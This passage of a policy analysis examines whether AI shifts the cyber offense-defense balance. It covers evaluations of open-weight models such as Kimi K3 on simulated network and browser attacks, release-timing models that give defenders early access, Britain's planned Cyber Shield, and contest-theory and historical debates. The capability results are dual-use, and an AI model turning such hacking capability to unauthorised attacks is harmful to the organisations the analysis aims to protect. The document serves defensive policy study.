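The gap in ability may have stayed about the same despite the shorter delay, because the leading models have been improving faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a delay of four to seven months means the best models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. An estimate from November 2025 had put the doubling time at eight months, and at that rate the older delay of six to ten months implied tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. The comparison is rough because the two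 estimates cover overlapping periods.

The shorter delay still hurts defenders, because repairs take time. A company that repairs 400 flaws a month can repair 4,000 in ten months but only 1,600 in four.

AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. In July, AISI and its American counterpart ran the next test, on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

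| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | step 11 | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 browser flaws | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no active defenders. Still, less than four months after Mythos Preview, a model that anyone would soon be able to download could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself.

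Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the release still gave attackers a much more capable model.

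Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting the best models no longer matters much, because open-weight ones are already very useful for attacks. The argument is convincing for poorly defended targets, because attackers don't need the best model to break into them. It was overstated for well-defended software in July, when Kimi K3 failed to take control in any of the 41 browser tests. Epoch AI's successful attacks on Firefox with an open-weight model have since made it more convincing.

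### How long to hold a model back

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models how an AI company should time a release. The company can give a new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides. The attacker and the defender then race to exploit or fix the same flaws.

The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out an exploit from the published fix. In each weekly round, a side tries one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model.

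If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and, once it is found, a 26% chance each week of writing an exploit. The attacker therefore needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The table applies the same calculation to their other estimates for a single flaw, leaving out exploits that attackers derive from a fix. The older model is Claude Opus 4.6.

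| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a fix after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better AI system doubles the attacker's lead in the model, partly because this system improved most at writing exploits. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. Users then need about nine more weeks to install the fix, and AI doesn't shorten that time in the model.

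In the full model, the attack rate rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as both sides moved together from the weakest AI model in the study to the strongest. The defender's overall losses hardly changed, but it benefited from having a better model than the attacker. When there were two flaws, the best policy was to give defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early, which brought the attack rate back down to 0.27.

The finding that early access helps is more reliable than the estimate of 24 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases. But the 24 weeks depend on an assumed penalty for delay that nobody has measured, and the best period was 12 weeks with only one flaw. A panel of AI-simulated experts estimated the success rates from test results. The model also covers a single race over at most three flaws, so it leaves out the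 lasting benefit of having fewer flaws in the code.

It also assumes that attackers get nothing better until the company releases its model, but competitors may release one first. Twenty-four weeks is about five and a half months, in the middle of AISI's range for how long open-weight models take to catch up. If a company planned to wait that long, the head start might end before it released its model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

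In the model, the defender as a whole also gets early access, whereas Glasswing reached about 200 organizations. If a program's maker isn't among them, there may be nobody with access looking for the program's flaws.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

A government can also try to build its own defensive assets. Britain's NCSC and its science ministry are planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find weaknesses and respond to attacks across many organizations. The NCSC argues that AI can cut some of an attacker's work from weeks to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

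Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes a planned system in which some agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker would, while others would contain threats and repair the weaknesses found. The system would scan important British networks, let organizations share what they learned, and block harmful websites across the country. It would start with government and critical industries.

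Most of this adds to K in the formula. A government can arrange to warn the whole country about an attack or block a website for everyone, which a company that sees the attack can't do. Such measures also spread a fixed cost over many organizations.

The plan doesn't solve Chismon's problem, since an agent that can act across the whole country could also break things nationwide. The NCSC's own update acknowledged "significant delivery challenges". Specialists told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep organizations from responding as fast as the AI, and that many break-ins result from weak passwords and misconfigured systems. One asked what would happen to all the flaws the system found. If nobody has time to fix them, the strict case applies again, because AI is plentiful but K is scarce.

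In July the NCSC had neither named any suppliers nor said when the system would be ready, according to CPO Magazine. The system may also depend on foreign models. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that Britain needs access to the best AI tools but should avoid becoming dependent on the companies that make them. The American suspension of Mythos 5 supports that warning, since a British system that relied on an American model could stop working because of a decision in Washington.

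### When the assets favor attack, and who is left out

These assets favor defense most clearly when a program's maker still supports it, gets a strong model early, and can deliver fixes quickly. Firefox in 2026 comes close to meeting these conditions. The assets help much less when a program's maker has gone out of business, or when a power station can shut down for repairs only once a year.

A state can use many of the same assets to attack. Lohn notes that states have some of the most advanced and secret capabilities, large teams, and networks that hide where an attack comes from. They are also the only attackers who can claim to be acting legitimately. An intelligence agency doesn't need an update channel to attack, and it can keep secret a flaw that a software maker would fix.

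Restricting a model may even help such an agency. Suppose the agency has early access and finds 100 flaws in a program. If the model is public, defenders might find and fix 60 of them within a year, leaving 40. If only a few organizations have the model and none of them works on that program, defenders might fix only ten, leaving 90. Giving the program's maker early access removes most of this advantage, so the choice of which software makers to include matters a great deal.

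Defense organizations and law enforcement agencies are among the 2,000 organizations and workspaces with access to Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. OpenAI's rules allow users to test only systems they own or have permission to test. Those rules don't apply to a state that builds its own model or runs an open-weight one.

Organizations with few other assets gain the least from early access to AI. Water systems, electricity providers and other essential services have long lacked the money, staff and time for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI's $1 billion program for such organizations begins in the United States, and OpenAI wants them to use the money within six months, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth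 is*.

Such organizations need more than free AI. A water company with one technician can't act on a list of 500 weaknesses, even if the list is free. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* therefore includes training and technical help as well as credits. OpenAI also lets security firms use its restricted models on behalf of their customers, who never get direct access (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026)). This could work well for a small company that already pays such a firm, but a company that can't afford one would still need to get help elsewhere.

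## When each side chooses its spending in response to the other

A company that hears about cheap AI hacking tools may spend more on security, and attackers may respond by trying harder or giving up. Most of the models so far take both budgets as given. When each side chooses its own budget, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices at which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

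### Equal opponents with cheaper tools

In the simplest ratio formula, an attacker who makes effort A against a defender's effort D succeeds with probability A/(A + D). Suppose the attacker gains V from a success, the defender loses V, and a unit of effort costs either side c. The attacker's expected profit is

V × A/(A + D) − cA.

One more unit of effort raises the attacker's chance by about D/(A + D)², so it pays to add effort until V × D/(A + D)² equals c. The defender's condition is V × A/(A + D)² = c. Both hold only if

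A = D = V/(4c).

Suppose a secret design is worth $1 million to each side and a day of expert work costs $1,000. Each side puts in 250 days, and the attacker succeeds half the time. If AI halves the cost of a day's work, each side puts in 500 days, still spending $250,000, and the attacker still succeeds half the time. More work on attack therefore doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks.

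Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, proves that the equilibrium is unique for a broad class of contests between identical opponents.

When the exponents are equal, the formula itself rules out any effect of scale. If they differ, scale still matters when both sides choose their spending. In the earlier variant, where the attacker's exponent is 1 and the defender's is 1.5, the attacker's equilibrium chance of success is 28% when the prize is worth 10 units of effort. It drops to 14% when the prize is worth 100 units and to about 6.5% when it is worth 1,000.

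### When only one side's costs fall

If the attacker pays c_A per unit and the defender pays c_D, the two conditions give A/D = c_D/c_A, so the attacker's chance of success is c_D/(c_A + c_D). In the table, the prize is still $1 million and the exponents are equal again.

| Attacker's cost per day | Defender's cost per day | Attacker's days | Defender's days | Attacker's chance | Each side spends |
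|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 250 | 250 | 50% | $250,000 |
| $500 | $1,000 | 444 | 222 | 67% | $222,000 |
| $100 | $1,000 | 826 | 83 | 91% | $83,000 |
| $100 | $100 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% | $250,000 |

When only the attacker's costs fall to a tenth, the defender cuts its work by two thirds, because it is so far behind that another day of work would no longer be worth $1,000. Unlike the companies that Murphy and Stone describe, which hardly respond at all, this defender spends less after weighing the threat carefully.

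The shift is smaller if each extra day costs more than the last, for example because a side runs out of good staff. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) models a sports race with costs that rise in this way, and the odds in that model depend on the square root of the cost ratio. Under this rule, a tenfold cost advantage gives the attacker a 76% chance of winning instead of 91%.

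Unequal stakes have the same effect as unequal costs. If each unit of effort costs both sides the same constant amount, a defender who would lose four times what the attacker would gain makes four times the effort, and the attacker succeeds 20% of the time. This favors defense against crimes like WannaCry, which did far more damage than it earned the attackers, but only if the victims bear most of the damage.

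### Making attack unprofitable

In these contests both sides choose at the same moment. Majumdar and Chavan, who proved when a defender can work through a finite list of attacks, also study a defender who moves first. The defender pays for its ability to find flaws and repair break-ins. The attacker sees this and then decides how hard to search. Five quantities determine the result:

- r, the attacker's search productivity, is the rate at which one unit of effort finds a usable flaw.
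- v is what the attacker gains per unit of time while a break-in lasts.
- c_A is the attacker's cost per unit of effort.
- m is the rate at which the defender finds and removes the flaw.
- μ is the rate at which the defender repairs a break-in, so that one lasts 1/μ on average.

An attacker who makes effort a finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m) and then gains v/μ on average. The first bit of effort is the most productive and brings in (r/m) × (v/μ) per unit. If that is no more than c_A, searching never pays. The attacker therefore stays away when

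m × μ ≥ v × r / c_A.

We write θ for the right-hand side. If mμ is less than θ, the attacker searches, and the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, θ is 4. A defender with both rates at 1 suffers a break-in half the time, and one with both rates at 2 deters the attack. If the attacker's search becomes ten times as productive, θ rises to 40, and the product of the defender's rates must also rise tenfold to keep deterring the attack. The defender can achieve this by raising each rate by a factor of about 3.2 or by raising one of them tenfold.

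The next table starts from both rates at 1.

| What improves tenfold | m × μ | θ | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Attacker's search | 1 | 40 | 84% |
| Attacker's search and defender's discovery | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| Attacker's search, defender's discovery and repair | 100 | 40 | 0% |
| The same, and attacker's effort costs a tenth as much | 100 | 400 | 50% |

If AI speeds up the search for flaws equally on both sides, the chance of a break-in stays the same. The defender gains only if repair speeds up too. In the last row, break-ins are as likely as at the start, but each lasts a tenth as long.

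Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's experiments, raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 0.6, raising the repair rate by 1 costs 1.2, and a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time. With θ at 4, the defender does best to spend 1.6 and deter the attack. With θ at 40, deterrence would cost 8.9 by their formulas, and the defender does better to spend 1.7, all of it on faster repair, and accept a 75% chance of a break-in. It spends about as much as before, but on recovering from attacks instead of deterring them. If AI also cuts the prices of discovery and repair to a tenth, deterrence costs only 0.9 and is the best choice again.

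Better defense can at first lead to more attempted attacks. With θ at 40 and the repair rate at 1, raising the discovery rate from 1 to 10 makes the attacker search almost twice as hard to keep up, though the chance of a break-in still falls from 84% to 50%. The attacker's effort shrinks as the discovery rate rises past 10, and stops at 40. A rise in attempted attacks can therefore mean that defenses are improving, which is one more reason to count successful attacks instead.

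The weakest assumption is that the attacker's gain depends on how long the break-in lasts. This assumption fits spying or the use of stolen computing power, but a thief who copies a customer database in the first hour keeps it after the repair. If a break-in brings a fixed gain G, the condition becomes m ≥ G × r/c_A. Repair then does not deter the attacker, and a tenfold rise in search productivity requires tenfold better discovery. The attacker also has to know how good the defense is. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data on real attacks.

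### The claim that the balance rarely changes

If each side responds to the other's improvements, large changes in technology might leave outcomes much as they were. Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that this has happened historically. Between 1400 and 2013, armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes, yet the share of the world's people who died in war each year had almost no long-run trend, though it swung widely.

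He finds the same stability in newer fields. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor security teams have won a decisive advantage. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly as fast as the online economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable change in biological attacks.

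Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers must protect their own computers. A technology that makes either attack or defense easier may therefore barely change the balance of power, because everyone has to do both.

Tabarrok has also argued for stability on the grounds that defenders adjust. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, so the Secret Service put presidents in armored cars and behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any protection that worked and cost less than the carriers it expected to lose. More kinds of protection are worth buying when the target is more valuable.

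This argument gives good reason to expect damage to rise less than a new weapon alone would suggest, but little reason to think the balance stays the same. Suppose $200 million of equipment per carrier is enough to stop the drones. No carriers sink, but the defender must spend $200 million per carrier to counter a threat that costs $10,000. By the usual definition, which compares what the two sides must spend, the balance has moved a long way toward attack.

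### Why war deaths are a poor measure

In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, O'Keefe agrees that the question deserves more careful study but denies that deaths measure the balance, because a global death rate averages over many different pairs of opponents. Strong defenses can even increase deaths by making wars longer, as in the First World War.

O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four largest political units of the distant past could have held. This is evidence that conquest has often worked, although better administration and transport also help large states hold together.

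O'Keefe also notes that a temporary advantage can have permanent effects, because the losers don't recover their country when defenses later improve. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe give examples of how much the time to adapt matters. Siege cannons made medieval castles vulnerable in the early fifteenth century, and Italian architects didn't design forts that could withstand them until the middle or end of that century. In 1940 France fell before it could adapt to German tactics. The Soviet Union lost about four million soldiers in the second half of 1941, most of them captured, but it had enough territory to retreat, learn and defend itself better by 1943.

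The death rates look less stable at the extremes. O'Keefe notes that no year before 1600 had more than 100 war deaths per 100,000 people, but such years came several times a century afterward. Deadlier weapons could explain this, but so could wars that involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed several percent of the country's people but barely affected the global death rate.

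Other objections concern attacks that haven't happened yet. Wei Dai, replying to Tabarrok, observed that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered pathogen has nothing to defend. The writer gwern added that past deaths are not evidence about weapons that states could have built but had no use for, such as nuclear bombs designed to spread as much radiation as possible. Rare events are also hard to learn from. If the risk of a catastrophic biological attack were 1% a year, the chance of going 50 years without one would still be about 60%.

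*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a 2026 essay, uses a fictional country to show how an average can hide a dangerous change. The country walls off its borders against an invader. A different neighbor has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would come back across the border. The wall removes that fear, so the country is now safer from invasion but more exposed to the pathogen. No single number for its balance would capture both changes.

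Tabarrok's evidence is still useful against the prediction that every powerful new technology brings a wave of destruction. It puts the burden of proof on people who expect such a wave from AI in fields where defenders have time to respond and attackers have something to lose. Neither condition clearly holds when the attackers are individuals with pathogens.

### What would test it

A proper test must track, over time and for the same kind of target, what attackers spend, what defenders spend, and how often attacks succeed. Deaths and breach counts cover only the last of these.

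| Attacker's cost of one success | Defender's spending | Successful attacks | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | steady | the balance hasn't changed |
| steady | rising | steady | the balance has moved toward attack, and defenders have made up for it |
| falling | steady | rising | the balance has moved toward attack, and defenders haven't made up for it |

Software would be the easiest place to start. Each year, researchers could pay independent teams to break into the current version of the same few products, record what each success cost, and ask the makers what they spent on security. Because many real attacks are secret, these staged tests would probably be more reliable than counts of known attacks.

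Researchers could also take two groups of products, one whose makers still issue fixes and one whose makers have stopped, and compare break-ins before and after the release of a strong open-weight model. If adjustment keeps outcomes stable, break-ins should rise in both groups and then fall back only in the group that still gets fixes. If they rise and stay high in both, adjustment is too slow or too expensive. If they rise in neither, Tabarrok's stronger claim gains support.

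### When a shift toward defense makes states worse off

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that making attack harder benefits states over only part of the range from easy to hard, though most scholars of the balance assume that it always does. In their model, two equal states choose how much to arm and then whether to attack. The winner of a war absorbs the loser and never needs an army again.

Let g be the number of defending troops per attacker that gives even odds, so a higher g means an easier attack. If war comes and neither state has to commit all its resources, each spends a share g/(1 + g)² of the value of victory on arms. Each campaign has a 1/(1 + g) chance of ending in stalemate, in which case the two sides must fight another.

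| g | Each state's arms, as a share of the value of victory | Chance of stalemate | Average number of campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 8% | 91% | 11 |
| 1/3 | 19% | 75% | 4 |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 19% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 8% | 9% | 1.1 |

Arms spending peaks when attack and defense are equally strong, because an extra soldier makes the most difference when the odds are close. At the peak, spending is one quarter of the prize, the same as in the symmetric Tullock contest.

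When defense is very strong, the war in the first row normally doesn't happen, because a small army is enough to deter it. This is the best outcome for both states. As attack gets easier, they need larger armies to keep the peace, until war looks better than paying for them. When attack is very easy, war is likely, but it is short and relatively cheap, and it ends the need for armies. The worst outcomes lie in between. If g falls from 10 to 1, arms spending triples and the average war has almost twice as many campaigns. The states benefit from a shift toward defense only if it goes far enough to make peace cheap to maintain.

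Bressler, Trager and Dafoe see this pattern in Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until larger professional armies and siege cannons made castles easier to take. Japan was unified around 1600 and then had more than 250 years of peace. They describe a similar pattern in China, which the state of Qin unified in nine years of conquest after two and a half centuries of war. In both cases conquest succeeded and a long peace came later, so we can't tell from them how often easy conquest leads to a long peace.

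The three scholars urge caution about their own result. Leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of slaughter, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. The result also fails if war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth it, which may be true today for many countries with nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies.

The argument applies poorly to crime, because a gang doesn't bring peace by successfully robbing a company. In the earlier $1 million contest, the attacker pays $100 for a day's work and the defender pays $1,000. If the defender's cost also falls to $100, its spending triples to $250,000, but its chance of keeping the $1 million rises from 9% to 50%. The company's expected outcome, net of its spending, improves from about $8,000 to $250,000. The two sides' combined outcome falls from about $835,000 to $500,000, but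 only because the gang loses more than the company gains. There is a case for counting both sides' gains when they are states and either might be the attacker, but few people would count a gang's gains.
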